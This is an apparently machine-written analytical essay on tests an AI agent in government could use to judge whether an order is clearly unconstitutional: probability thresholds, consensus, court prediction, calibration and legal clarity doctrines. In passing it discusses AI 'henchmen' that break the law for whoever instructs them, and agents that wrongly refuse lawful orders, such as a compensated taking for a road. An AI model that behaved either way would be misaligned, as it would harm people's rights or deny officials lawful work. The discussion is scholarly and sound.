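# How an AI Could Tell That an Order Is Clearly Unconstitutional: Confidence, Consensus and Court Prediction

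## The problem and the three proposed tests

A government order is unconstitutional when it conflicts with the constitution, the body of law that gives each part of a government its powers and limits what those parts may do to people. Sometimes the official who gives the order lacks the power to do so. A US president who created a new federal crime by decree would be using a power that the Constitution leaves to Congress. Sometimes the official has the power but uses it in a way that violates a right. Police may investigate robberies, but the Fourth Amendment protects people "against unreasonable searches and seizures". Many orders are unconstitutional only on one reading of the constitution, and lawyers disagree about which reading is correct.

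Under some proposals for AI systems in government, an AI system would refuse an order that is clearly unconstitutional, and would carry out, query or pass to a human an order that is only arguably unlawful. This rule needs a test of "clearly" that a machine can apply before it acts. The three candidates are a probability that the order is unconstitutional; agreement among judges, methods of interpretation or AI models; and a forecast of how courts would rule.

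American courts normally decide whether an order was constitutional, usually after officials have carried it out. A judge needs a case to rule on, and people tend to sue, or object at their own trial, once the government has acted. The main exceptions are injunctions, where a judge forbids a threatened act, and search warrants, where a judge approves a search in advance.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) shows how long courts can take to settle a constitutional question. In June 2019, police in Virginia applied for a warrant to get Google's location records for phones within 150 metres of a robbed credit union. The trial judge found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but let the evidence in under an exception for police who act in good faith. An appeals panel found that no search had happened, and the full appeals court then split evenly on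 that question. In June 2026, seven years after the police got the data, the Supreme Court held that they had conducted a search. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) explains that the Court left open whether this particular warrant was reasonable and sent the case back for a decision on that.

Whoever receives an order cannot wait seven years. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts through a computer instead of only answering questions, might have authority to issue a subpoena, search tax records or cut off a benefit. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that agents which act in the world will in practice comply with the law or break it, whatever their legal status. So the agent must judge the order before deciding whether to carry it out, usually with no ruling on that order to consult.

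### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argued that the law should require AI agents in high-stakes work, especially government work, to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. A law-following AI would also avoid illegal means of carrying out a lawful order. The authors call its opposite an AI henchman, an agent that is loyal to the person instructing it and breaks the law whenever that serves the person and the risk looks acceptable. Because current models can already read statutes and judgments in ordinary language, the authors expect the agent to reason about the law roughly as an official does, without engineers translating statutes into code rule by rule. Someone would have to demonstrate that the agent follows the law before a government could deploy it. The proposal has a partial human precedent in soldiers' duty to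 disobey some unlawful orders and civil servants' right to refuse them, though the extent of that right is unclear.

The emphasis is on government because penalties after the fact are weak deterrents for officials. A person whose rights an official has violated can sue, and prosecutors can bring charges in bad cases. But immunity doctrines block many suits, and when a suit succeeds, the government often pays the damages, so the official loses little. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) adds that a pardon may protect an official from criminal punishment. The deterrents that remain don't work on an AI agent, because it has no career and can't be imprisoned.

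O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prisoner who needs a daily medicine to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. To punish the prisoner for a disrespectful remark, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue under section 1983, the federal statute that allows suits against state officials for violating constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner gets no compensation. The AI is not a "person" under the statute, the prisoner has no claim against the medical staff because they acted on a forged note, and the state is immune from suit. The prisoner loses their eyesight in both cases, which is a reason to want a refusal before the harm occurs, even where damages are available.

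The larger worry behind the prison case is an illegal seizure of power. Anyone who attempts one needs soldiers, police and clerks to go along, and some of them may decline. A workforce of AI henchmen would remove that obstacle. The workshop that Lawfare reports on brought more than forty scholars to Cambridge in August 2025. They disagreed about how well liability would discipline private companies that use AI agents, but few disputed that it would deter AI agents in government less than it deters human officials. That claim is plausible on its face, though people who attend a workshop on law-following AI are not a random sample of lawyers.

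O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how an agent should make decisions when the law is unclear, and list this as a question for research. They also doubt that an agent should have to avoid every action it thinks may be unlawful, because nobody expects perfect compliance from people and it is often hard to predict how a law will apply.

### Wrongful refusal and wrongful compliance

An agent that screens orders can make two kinds of mistake. It can refuse an order that was lawful or reasonably arguable (wrongful refusal), or carry out an order that was clearly unconstitutional (wrongful compliance). A stricter screen reduces wrongful compliance but increases wrongful refusal. The agent can reduce both only by getting better at recognizing which orders are clearly unconstitutional.

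Suppose an agent carries out an order on which good lawyers disagree, and a court strikes the order down two years later. Under these definitions, the agent has committed neither error, although the order turned out to be unconstitutional, because the rule is designed to leave such orders to the courts.

One reason for an AI to refuse only clearly unconstitutional orders is that elected officials and their lawyers have some claim to act on their own view of an open question. In the US the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether an AI that refused to follow one would intrude on that authority. They also worry that an AI relying on its own legal reasoning might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and act on them. If one clerk refuses an order because of a mistaken view of the law, a colleague can usually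 do the work, but the same mistake in a model that a department runs in thousands of copies stops a lawful programme everywhere at once. Reserving refusal for clear cases limits the damage, and lawyers will recognise the idea from James Bradley Thayer's 1893 rule for courts that review statutes.

The obvious objection is that some harms from arguable orders are permanent, such as a prisoner's loss of sight, and a later court ruling cannot undo them. Most versions of the rule therefore include an option between obeying and refusing, such as asking for the legal basis or referring the order to a human lawyer. This makes the rule less harsh, but someone still has to decide which orders are clearly unconstitutional.

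### Probability, consensus and court prediction

In the most direct test, the agent estimates the probability that the order is unconstitutional and refuses if the estimate exceeds a set level, say 95%. A government could choose the level to suit the stakes, lower for a drone strike than for a parking fine, and could check the agent's past estimates against some record of correct answers. A model can easily produce a figure of 95%, but the figure is useful only if about 95% of the orders that receive it are unconstitutional. Checking this requires correct answers, and for constitutional questions it is not obvious where those should come from.

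The consensus test counts an order as clearly unconstitutional if all the judges or models consulted reach that conclusion, or if all the interpretive methods lead to it. This avoids relying on one model's rating of its own certainty. An interpretive method is a theory of how to read a constitution. Originalists look for what the words meant when people adopted them, others reason mainly from past decisions, and others ask what a provision is for. Agreement among readers with such different approaches seems to be good evidence that an order is clearly unconstitutional. The evidence is weaker when their errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to make the same mistakes on the same questions. Five models trained on much the same text may provide little more evidence than one model asked five times.

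Under court prediction, the AI predicts how a court would rule on an order instead of judging directly whether the order is constitutional. Court rulings are public, so anyone can score the predictions. The test also ties the AI to a human authority, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues consider it, though they note that some rules binding the executive rarely reach a court.

The three tests overlap in practice. A forecast of a ruling is a probability, and a vote of nine models to one is easy to read as a 90% probability. The reliability of these probabilities therefore matters to all three tests.

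### Measuring confidence

Confidence here means the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. Researchers can ask the model to state it in words or numbers, estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs, or ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. These three methods can give different results.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, then of the answers it gives with 90% confidence about 90% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence, find the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers:

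$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of answers in the band that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence.

The Brier score skips the bands. It takes the difference between each probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, squares it, and averages:

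$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gets a Brier score of 0.25.

Suppose a model answers ten questions about whether an order is constitutional. It gives five answers with 90% confidence, and all five are right. It gives the other five with 60% confidence, and two are right.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Sum of squared differences |
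|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 5 (100%) | 0.10 | 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 (40%) | 0.20 | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 |

The ECE is half of 0.10 plus half of 0.20, or 0.15. The Brier score is 1.45 divided by ten, or 0.145.

Now suppose that one of the five 90% answers was wrong. The share right in that band falls to 80%, so the model has gone from underconfident to overconfident in the band that matters most for refusals. The ECE stays the same, because the gap is still 0.10 and the ECE doesn't depend on a gap's direction. The Brier score rises to 0.225, because the wrong answer contributes 0.81 to the average where a right one contributed 0.01.

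A model can also have a low ECE and be useless for finding clear cases. If it gives 70% confidence to all ten answers and gets seven right, its ECE is zero, but it never marks any answer as surer than the rest. Its Brier score is 0.21, worse than the 0.145 of the original model, which also got seven right.

### Three sample orders

It helps to have fixed examples on which to try the tests.

- Order A: close a newspaper because it has criticised the president.
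- Order B: analyse the movements of all residents, using phone location data bought from commercial brokers, without a warrant.
- Order C: take a family's house to build a public road, and pay them compensation.

A test should classify Order A as clearly unconstitutional. The First Amendment protects the freedom of the press, and the order states a forbidden reason. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court struck down a state law that a judge had used to shut a newspaper for its attacks on local officials. The vote was five to four, so the question was once close. Later decisions have built on the majority's position, and none of the main interpretations of the First Amendment would let a president close a paper for criticism.

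Order C tests for wrongful refusals. An agent may refuse to remove a family from their home against their will because the instruction sounds like an abuse. But the Fifth Amendment says that private property shall not "be taken for public use, without just compensation", which assumes that the government may take property if it pays. The example also assumes that a statute authorises the road and that the owners can dispute the price in court. Lawyers argue about what counts as public use, and in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) the Supreme Court split five to four over taking homes for private redevelopment, but the main dissent treated a public road as uncontroversial.

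Order B is the hard one, and agencies already do something like it on a smaller scale. FBI director Kash Patel told a Senate hearing in March 2026 that the bureau buys commercial data in a way "consistent with the Constitution", according to KIOS's *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant* (2026). It also quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI can assemble such records into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and at massive scale.

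The case against Order B starts from *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's past phone locations from a mobile carrier, and that they generally need a warrant. In *Chatrie* the Court extended this to Google's records, which locate a phone to within about twenty metres roughly every two minutes, and held that even a short stretch of data is protected. It also rejected the argument that users give up their privacy by letting Google hold the data. A person whose weather app sells their location seems to be in much the same position. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* quotes Laperruque, who compares the purchases to police paying a landlord for a spare key to a home they have no warrant to search.

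But in both cases the government compelled a company to hand over its records, whereas in Order B it buys them. Senator Tom Cotton defended the FBI on this ground: "The key words are commercially available," he said, according to Jacobs (2026), in *FBI admits buying Americans' location data and says it won't stop*. Scholars disagree. Kerr (2021), in *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment*, concluded that the government may buy location data without a warrant, though he wrote before *Chatrie*. Tokson (2024), in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, argues that the Constitution protects much of this data, but reports that most of the government bodies concerned treat buying it as a valid way round the restriction. Resch found no court that had squarely decided the question. In November, Solove (2026), in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, answered "Maybe" to whether the government can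 still buy personal data after *Chatrie*. Civil liberties groups were still asking Congress that month to close the "data broker loophole", according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, which suggests they accept that the loophole exists.

Order B goes further than the purchases in these disputes because it covers every resident, not a list of suspects, and the opinions in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both emphasize the danger of surveillance that reaches everyone. A careful lawyer might well think the order more likely unconstitutional than not, but that still falls short of beyond reasonable dispute. The answer also depends on when it is given. A model whose training data ends before June 2026 will have no information about *Chatrie* unless it looks the case up, and a single Supreme Court ruling on purchases could move Order B into the same class as Order A or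 Order C.

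## What lawyers mean by a clear violation

American judges have said since the early republic that they will strike down a statute only if it clearly violates the constitution. James Bradley Thayer gave the best-known statement of this idea in 1893, in *The Origin and Scope of the American Doctrine of Constitutional Law*. He argued that a judge must first decide whether the statute conflicts with the constitution and, if it does, then ask whether lawmakers could rationally have thought otherwise. The court may disregard the statute only if the lawmakers' mistake is "so clear that it is not open to rational question". Under this clear-mistake rule, a judge can be fairly sure that a statute is unconstitutional and still have to uphold it.

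Thayer taught at Harvard and was writing against lawyers who wanted courts to strike down economic regulation, but his reasons apply more widely. A legislature cannot pass a law without first deciding that it has the power to, so the constitution gives it the job of interpreting that power first. Its interpretation is often the only one, because a law reaches a court only if someone has a private interest in suing. He also thought that the constitution leaves lawmakers a range of choices on many questions, and that "whatever choice is rational is constitutional". Finally, he wanted the public to understand how much harm a legislature can lawfully do, so that voters would hold legislators responsible for it instead of relying on judges.

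### Did judges follow the rule?

Thayer said he was restating an accepted doctrine, and as evidence he quoted about a dozen state supreme court decisions and five U.S. Supreme Court decisions. Webb (2024), in *The Lost History of Judicial Restraint*, checked the claim against more than forty treatises and reference works and hundreds of decisions from 1780 to 1900, and concluded that the consensus was broader than Thayer had shown. Under the three linked rules Webb describes, judges presumed a statute was constitutional, struck it down only for a clear violation, and required the violation to be beyond a reasonable doubt. Two decisions in which the Supreme Court overrode Congress, *Dred Scott* (1857) on slavery and the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883) on racial discrimination, pushed treatise writers and state judges towards the reasonable doubt standard.

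Spitzer (2022), in *Reasoning v. Rhetoric*, replies that courts had never consistently established or applied any such doctrine. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" is a standard of proof for criminal trials, and Spitzer argues that it makes little sense on a divided court. When some judges dissent with good reasons, the majority can hardly claim that no reasonable doubt exists, yet courts regularly strike down statutes over dissents. Spitzer sees the phrase as rhetoric that state judges recite mostly when they are upholding a statute anyway.

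The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Webb describes rules that lawyers widely accepted "if not always practiced," and a formula can appear in every treatise even if it determines the outcome of few cases.

Spitzer's point about dissents is awkward for an AI that refuses only clear violations, because such an AI depends on courts that enforce rules before they are clear. Order A, closing a newspaper for criticising the president, is an easy case today largely because of *Near v. Minnesota*, in which four of the nine justices dissented. If the majority had applied the clear-mistake rule literally, it would have upheld the Minnesota law, and Order A would now be a harder case. The majority helped make the rule against such closures clear by enforcing it while it was still in dispute.

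Law & Liberty's *Why Thayer is Clearly Mistaken about Judicial Restraint*, by the legal scholar John McGinnis, makes a different complaint. It accepts that early American judges required a clear conflict, but argues that Thayer misunderstood why. By the 1890s lawyers had absorbed the English legal philosopher John Austin's view that judges make law wherever its wording doesn't settle a question. Someone who believes this will see an unclear clause as a gap, and may well prefer that the legislature fill it. Early judges believed instead that an unclear clause had a meaning that trained readers could largely discover by legal methods. They owed the public clarity as proof that they had decided on legal grounds and not on policy. Law & Liberty's *The Common Law Roots of the Duty of Clarity* adds that judges under this duty could still examine a text's meaning closely, so a statute did not survive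 merely because some possible reading allowed it.

Thayer also expected judges to interpret the constitution before they deferred to anyone. He thought that rational people would often still disagree about its meaning afterward, whereas McGinnis thinks that the right methods remove most of the doubt. Calabresi (2019) concludes in *Originalism and James Bradley Thayer* that nobody can consistently be both an originalist and a follower of Thayer.

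For an AI system, the question is how much work to do before calling a legal issue arguable. The Fourth Amendment's word "unreasonable" is vague, and an agent that did little work could call nearly every search arguable on that ground. If McGinnis is right, that agent has stopped too early. Even if Thayer is right, it needs to read the cases before it can tell which views are rational.

### Soldiers, officials and state courts

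Lawyers also use tests of clarity to decide whether to blame a person for an act, or whether one court should overturn another's decision. These tests measure different things.

Soldiers are the closest legal parallel to an AI agent under orders. US military law lets soldiers infer that an order is lawful, and they disobey at their own risk. The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. In the leading case, *United States v. Calley* (1973), Lieutenant William Calley had killed unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam and said he was following his captain's orders. The military appeals court upheld his murder conviction. It approved a test under which orders are no excuse if a person "of ordinary sense and understanding" would know them to be unlawful. Calley's lawyers wanted a test based on soldiers of the lowest understanding, but the court thought no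 version of the test could have helped him.

*Obligations Assumed By Enlistment*, part of an older legal treatise, quotes a more forgiving rule that orders should protect a soldier who might reasonably believe the officer had good grounds for them. This allows for facts that the officer knows and the soldier does not. Firing on a house may be murder if a family is hiding there and lawful if it shelters snipers, and the soldier outside may be unable to tell which is the case. An AI agent that sees only the text of a request will often be in the same position.

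Qualified immunity protects civilian officials from paying damages for a constitutional violation unless the right was "clearly established" when they acted. In *Ashcroft v. al-Kidd* (2011), the Supreme Court said that existing precedent must have placed the question "beyond debate". The government had arrested Abdullah al-Kidd as a witness in a terrorism case but never called him to testify, and he alleged that the arrest was a pretext for detaining him as a suspect. The Court found no violation. It added that the attorney general would have been immune anyway, because no court had yet held that such a motive made this kind of arrest unconstitutional.

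A strict reading of that standard requires an earlier case on similar facts, but some abuses are so flagrant that no official has tried them before. *Hope v. Pelzer* (2002) allows some exceptions. The Supreme Court denied immunity to Alabama prison guards who had handcuffed a prisoner to a hitching post in the sun for seven hours, although no precedent matched the facts exactly. It held that officials can have fair warning that their conduct is unlawful even in a new situation.

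The third rule applies when a state prisoner asks a federal court for habeas corpus, a review of whether the imprisonment is lawful. Since 1996 a federal statute has barred relief on most points that a state court has decided, unless its decision was contrary to law that the Supreme Court had clearly established, or applied that law unreasonably. *Terry Williams v. Taylor* (2000) is the leading case. The Supreme Court has since explained that the prisoner must show an error "beyond any possibility for fairminded disagreement", so a state court's decision can be wrong and still stand.

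According to *Clarity Doctrines* (Re 2019), the justices in *Terry Williams* refused to treat a state court's view as reasonable just because one judge had agreed with it. This seems right, since a single judge may be mistaken. But the Court later took wide disagreement among lower courts as a sign that it had not given them clear guidance. So even people who apply the test professionally have not settled how many dissenters make a question arguable.

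### Certainty, disagreement and obviousness

Re argues that a judge who calls the law clear is taking an action that decides who wins, not reporting a plain fact about words. The right meaning of "clear" therefore depends on the purpose of the rule in question. He distinguishes two main versions of clarity. One is certainty, where the deciding court is sure of the right answer, and the other is predictability, where other readers would predictably reach the same answer. A hard mathematical puzzle may be clear to an expert who is certain of the answer, but unclear in the sense of predictability because most people who try it will fail.

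The justices divided along this line in *Terry Williams*. Justice Stevens, writing for four of them, would have let a federal court grant relief if careful study gave it a "firm conviction" of constitutional error, even if the state court's ruling had looked entirely reasonable at first. The five-justice majority looked instead at what precedent had already established.

Re shows the practical difference with two cases about whether a suspect's youth affects when police must give the *Miranda* warnings about the right to silence. In *Yarborough v. Alvarado* (2004), a habeas case, the Court held that its precedents had not clearly answered the question. In *J.D.B. v. North Carolina* (2011), it considered the question directly and confidently answered yes. Both votes were five to four, and Justice Kennedy was in both majorities. His votes are consistent if clarity means predictability, because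 the Court had never explicitly said that age mattered. The *Alvarado* dissenters were also consistent, because they believed the precedents already pointed to the Court's later answer.

*Calley* involves a different idea, an illegality that an ordinary person would see without study. This differs from certainty. In Stevens's example, the judge ends up convinced by an argument that was not apparent at first. An order can also seem unconstitutional at first when it isn't, as with Order C, the taking of a family's house for a road.

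Each kind of clarity corresponds roughly to a test that an AI might use.

| Kind of clarity | Legal example | Nearest test for an AI | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader is certain after study | Stevens's opinion in *Terry Williams* | Probability | Wrongful refusal by an overconfident reader |
| No reasonable reader disagrees | Thayer's rule; the fair-minded jurist test | Consensus | Wrongful compliance, if one eccentric reader counts as reasonable disagreement |
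| Decided cases leave no debate | "Clearly established" law | Court prediction | Wrongful compliance with an abuse that no court has yet seen |
| Anyone can see it without study | Manifestly unlawful orders | No close match | Wrongful compliance when the illegality is technical; wrongful refusal when a lawful order looks harsh |

The mistakes in the table are drawn partly from Re, who warns that judges tend to regard their own views as clearly correct, so a test of certainty can turn into an ordinary decision on the merits. Tests of predictability tend to have the opposite problem, because courts keep raising the standard until only an earlier case with the same facts meets it.

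The table also doesn't show that a ruling can be predictable without consensus among the justices. If their views are well known, a forecaster may be 95% sure that the Supreme Court will strike down an order by five votes to four, even though four justices will argue that the ruling is wrong. An agent that relies on forecasts alone would refuse this order as clearly unconstitutional, but Thayer would have upheld it.

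The military test is hard to apply to a language model because "without study" has no natural meaning for one. A model can read every relevant judgment in the time a soldier takes to read the order. Developers who wanted a test of obviousness would have to define it by what an ordinary person would notice, and the model would have to predict that.

Some judges think that trying to define clarity is hopeless. Justice Kavanaugh has asked whether a statute is clear when the arguments favour one reading by 60 to 40, or only at 80 to 20, and how anyone could tell that a text had reached either figure. Re agrees that it is unclear what such numbers mean. An 80 might be a score for the strength of the arguments, the chance that a reader would keep the same view after learning everything relevant, or the share of qualified readers who would agree. He thinks that a court should explain in words why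 a case is clear enough, although others would replace some clarity rules with voting rules, such as a required supermajority. If an AI reports that an order is "95% unconstitutional", its developers need to say which of these quantities they mean.

Doerfler (2023), in *How Clear is "Clear"?*, is less troubled by the lack of one standard. He argues that calling a text clear means it is clear enough for present purposes, and that legal rules should require different amounts of clarity because they have different purposes. His argument concerns statutes but also works for constitutions. He also responds to critics who worry that a judge can call a text "clear" or "unclear" to get the result he wants. Doerfler answers that the judge can as easily distort a judgment of "more likely than not", so abolishing clarity rules would only shift the dispute to those judgments.

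Doerfler also separates evidence rules, which govern what a judge reads and in what order, from decision rules, which govern what a judge does if doubt remains. Decision rules rest on a view about which mistake is safer. The proposed rule for AI is a decision rule, so the agent should apply it only after using all the legal sources it has, and how much clarity the rule requires should depend on how harmful each mistake would be.

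### The tests applied to Orders A and B

Order A is clear in nearly every sense in the table, and even an ordinary American is likely to know that a president may not close a newspaper for criticising him. It may fail only the requirement of a decided case, because *Near* was about a state law and a judge's order. An agent that insisted on matching facts might find no precedent for a president who closes a paper by command. Without something like the allowance in *Hope v. Pelzer*, it would then carry out the most flagrant of the three orders.

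Nunn and Trammell (2021) distinguish controlling law, which is roughly binding precedent, from settled law. *Near* bound the lower courts as soon as the justices announced it, but the close vote gave lawyers reason to think that the question was still contested. Other points are settled without any significant precedent, such as the rule that each state has two senators. An agent that searches only for a binding case will treat some contested questions as settled and fail to recognize some settled ones.

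Order B, the analysis of every resident's movements from purchased phone data, could be clearly unconstitutional in one sense but not in another. One reader might be certain after studying *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* that the order is unconstitutional, while another might be just as sure that the government may buy what anyone else can buy, as Kerr concluded before *Chatrie*. If clarity means one reader's certainty, whether the order counts as clearly unconstitutional depends on which reader the government has installed.

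Order B is not a clear violation by the other measures, since scholars are divided and no court has ruled on such purchases. Many people would immediately find the plan outrageous, but that reaction doesn't settle whether buying data counts as a search. The Supreme Court might still hold one day that its earlier cases had already implied the answer, as it did with the *Miranda* question. By then, an agent that followed the rule could have helped violate the rights of a great many people.

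That problem is worse for some rights than for others. Hessick and Richardson (2021) argue that qualified immunity devalues indeterminate rights, such as those under the Fourth Amendment, because it depends on how clear the legal doctrine is. Courts decide case by case which searches are "unreasonable", so an official can usually find some difference between the present search and the last one a court condemned. A rule that has AI refuse only clear violations would share this bias and protect newspapers better than location records.

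### From legislatures to chains of command

Moyn and Stern (2025) describe the clear-mistake rule as a theory of Congress's prerogative against the judiciary. An AI agent instructed by an official is in a different position from a court reviewing an act of Congress, so each reason for deference needs to be checked separately.

There is a good case for applying Thayer's rule to an AI agent judging a president's order. Thayer was writing about legislation, but he said more broadly that the constitution's single true meaning is not the final question when a court judges the acts of "another department, officer, or individual". A president, like a legislature, must decide that the constitution allows an act before taking it, and voters elected the president, not the software. An agent also has less standing than a court to overrule anyone, because judges hold an office under the constitution,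 hear both sides and publish their reasons. If even judges should hold back in doubtful cases, there seems little reason for a subordinate program to be bolder.

Deference means something different for a subordinate than for a judge. A judge who upholds a doubtful statute leaves in place what other people have done, but a subordinate who defers to a doubtful order carries out the act. *Little v. Barreme* (1804) shows how little protection an order might give. Congress had authorised the navy to seize certain ships sailing to French ports. President Adams's administration told its captains to seize ships sailing from French ports as well, and Captain George Little obeyed. The Supreme Court held Little personally liable for the seizure because the order could not make it lawful. Modern immunity rules protect officers more, but they excuse the officer from paying damages without making the act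 lawful.

The reasons for that leniency mostly don't apply to software. As Re notes, a leading argument for qualified immunity is that fear of unforeseeable lawsuits might deter officials from useful work. Soldiers get some latitude because they must act at once, can't look up the law, and face punishment if they refuse a lawful order. An AI agent doesn't pay damages or face court-martial, and it can usually consult the law before it acts. If developers copied "clearly established" or "manifestly unlawful" into its instructions, they would give the agent an excuse designed for people under pressures it doesn't face.

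Thayer's argument for respecting legislatures' judgment also depends on how legislatures make decisions. Two chambers usually have to pass a bill, they vote in public, and voters can remove the members who supported it. One official can issue an order in an afternoon, in secret, without considering the constitution. A written opinion from government lawyers is some evidence that somebody considered it, but not strong evidence that their answer was reasonable. For example, in 2002 the Justice Department advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it matched the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure. It withdrew that advice two years later.

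Later court review is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. If agents carry out every arguable order because they expect judges to review it later, and judges then defer to the government under the clear-mistake rule, nobody decides what the constitution requires. Spitzer's account of court practice suggests that courts today are seldom that deferential. The bigger problem is that many orders never reach a court. If the government buys people's location data, they are unlikely to find out, and they cannot sue over a purchase they don't know about.

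The argument from lesser standing still seems strong against an agent that would refuse any order it believes to be unconstitutional. But it is an argument for modesty, which doesn't require obedience. A modest agent can ask what authority an order rests on, which a court reviewing a statute seldom needs to do. The answer should affect how much benefit of the doubt the order gets. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Justice Jackson explained in his concurrence that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act and at its "lowest ebb" when the act goes against Congress's will.

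An order to take land under a road-building statute therefore rests on a legislature's judgment, and Thayer's reasons apply to it almost unchanged. They apply less well to an order based only on the president's own view of his or her power, and hardly at all to an order that a prison warden improvises. With Order B, the agent could begin by asking which statute, if any, authorises the agency to buy data on the whole population's movements.

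## Theory: refusing above a set probability

Three years before the law review article on law-following AI, its lead author published a rough version of the decision rule in a blog post, O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI 1* (2022). The post gives it as pseudocode, which is program logic in ordinary words, with three branches:

- If an action is clearly illegal, the AI doesn't take it.
- If the action may be illegal, the AI gives the facts, without slanting them, to an adviser called the Counselor and asks what legal consequences to expect. It weighs these against the benefit to the person it works for, then decides.
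- Otherwise, the AI acts.

The Counselor could be a human lawyer, a separate program or a routine inside the same AI. O'Keefe rejected the simpler goal of minimising lawbreaking because it would make the AI too cautious to be useful.

To run this program, a developer would need at least four numbers: a cutoff between "clearly illegal" and "maybe illegal", another between "maybe illegal" and safe, a value for the harm from legal consequences, and a value for the benefit. The post gives none of them. The value for the benefit causes the most trouble in government, because an official who wants to stay in power illegally has a great deal to gain from an illegal order. An AI that counted this gain might decide that the order was worth the legal risk. A government AI agent should instead count the harm that each kind of mistake does to the public. Those harms also determine the cutoffs.

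### Deriving the threshold

Suppose for now that the agent can only refuse or comply. Let $p$ be the probability that the order is unconstitutional, $R$ the cost of a wrongful refusal and $C$ the cost of a wrongful compliance. Refusing is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)R$. Complying has an expected cost of $pC$. Refusal is cheaper when

$$(1-p)R < pC, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{R}{R+C}.$$

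If wrongly refusing an order is as bad as wrongly obeying one, the agent should refuse whenever the order is more likely than not to be unconstitutional. A threshold of 95% implies that wrongly refusing is 19 times as bad as wrongly obeying ($R = 19C$), because 0.95 divided by 0.05 is 19.

Some legal theorists derive the standard of proof in criminal trials in the same way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 90%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) uses the same arithmetic to propose a marking scheme for AI tests. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so a model should answer only if its confidence is above $t$. At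 a threshold of 95%, the penalty is 19 points. Most of the popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper give no credit for admitting uncertainty, which makes guessing the best policy and prepares models poorly for a job in which they must sometimes say that they can't tell.

A ratio of 19 to one is hard to defend for most orders. If the agent wrongly refuses to stop a prisoner's medicine, the prison supplies some pills it didn't have to, but if it wrongly complies, the prisoner may go blind. Suppose the second mistake is 1,000 times as bad as the first. The agent should then refuse whenever the probability that the order is unconstitutional is above about 0.1%, a far lower threshold than Thayer's rule implies.

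Lawson's *Time, Institutions, and Adjudication* (2015) points out that the amount of the Constitution that counts as clear can range from almost everything to almost nothing, depending on how much certainty is required. The choice of threshold can therefore do more than the legal analysis to determine whether an order counts as clearly unconstitutional.

### What could justify a 95% threshold?

One possible justification is deference to an official's reasonable view of the law. When software overrules that view, something is lost even if the software is right. Adding this loss to the formula as a fixed amount $D$ for every refusal raises the threshold to $(R+D)/(R+C)$. If $R$ and $C$ are both 10 and $D$ is 9, the threshold is 95%. Without $D$, a 95% threshold would require treating a wrongful refusal as 19 times as bad as a wrongful compliance.

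But a president who orders a newspaper closed for criticising him has no such claim, so $D$ should disappear when the order is clearly unconstitutional. $D$ then applies only to arguable orders, so the agent must already know whether the order is arguable. A developer could avoid this circularity by redefining $p$ as the probability that the order is *clearly* unconstitutional. That definition would already include the deference, so adding a 95% threshold would count the same concern twice.

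Legitimacy is a more practical reason. The workshop on law-following AI that Lawfare reports on discussed "overrefusal", and how well developers avoid it may affect whether people accept the constraint as reasonable. An agency tired of false alarms may replace the agent with one that never refuses, and the public would lose its protection against orders that really are unconstitutional. This is a good reason to treat the harm of a wrongful refusal as greater than the delay to one order, though it's hard to see how anyone would arrive at a factor of 19.

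The third reason is that thousands of copies of a model may repeat one mistaken refusal, but they would repeat a mistaken compliance too. If repetition multiplies $R$ and $C$ equally, $R/(R+C)$ doesn't change. Repetition raises the threshold only if it increases the harm from refusal by a larger factor than the harm from compliance. The opposite seems more likely, because a human can usually override a mistaken refusal within days, while an illegal seizure of power that thousands of agents helped carry out may be permanent.

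### Adding a human reviewer

The case for 95% is better if the agent can refer an order to a human lawyer. Let $H$ be the loss from a referral, including the delay, and assume for now that the lawyer is always right. Referral is better than compliance when $H < pC$, and better than refusal when $H < (1-p)R$. The agent should therefore comply if $p$ is below $H/C$, refuse if it is above $1 - H/R$, and refer the order if it falls in between.

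| Situation | $R$ | $C$ | $H$ | Refuse above (no referral) | Comply below | Refuse above (with referral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes equally bad | 100 | 100 | 5 | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| Compliance ten times worse | 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 9% | 0.5% | 95% |
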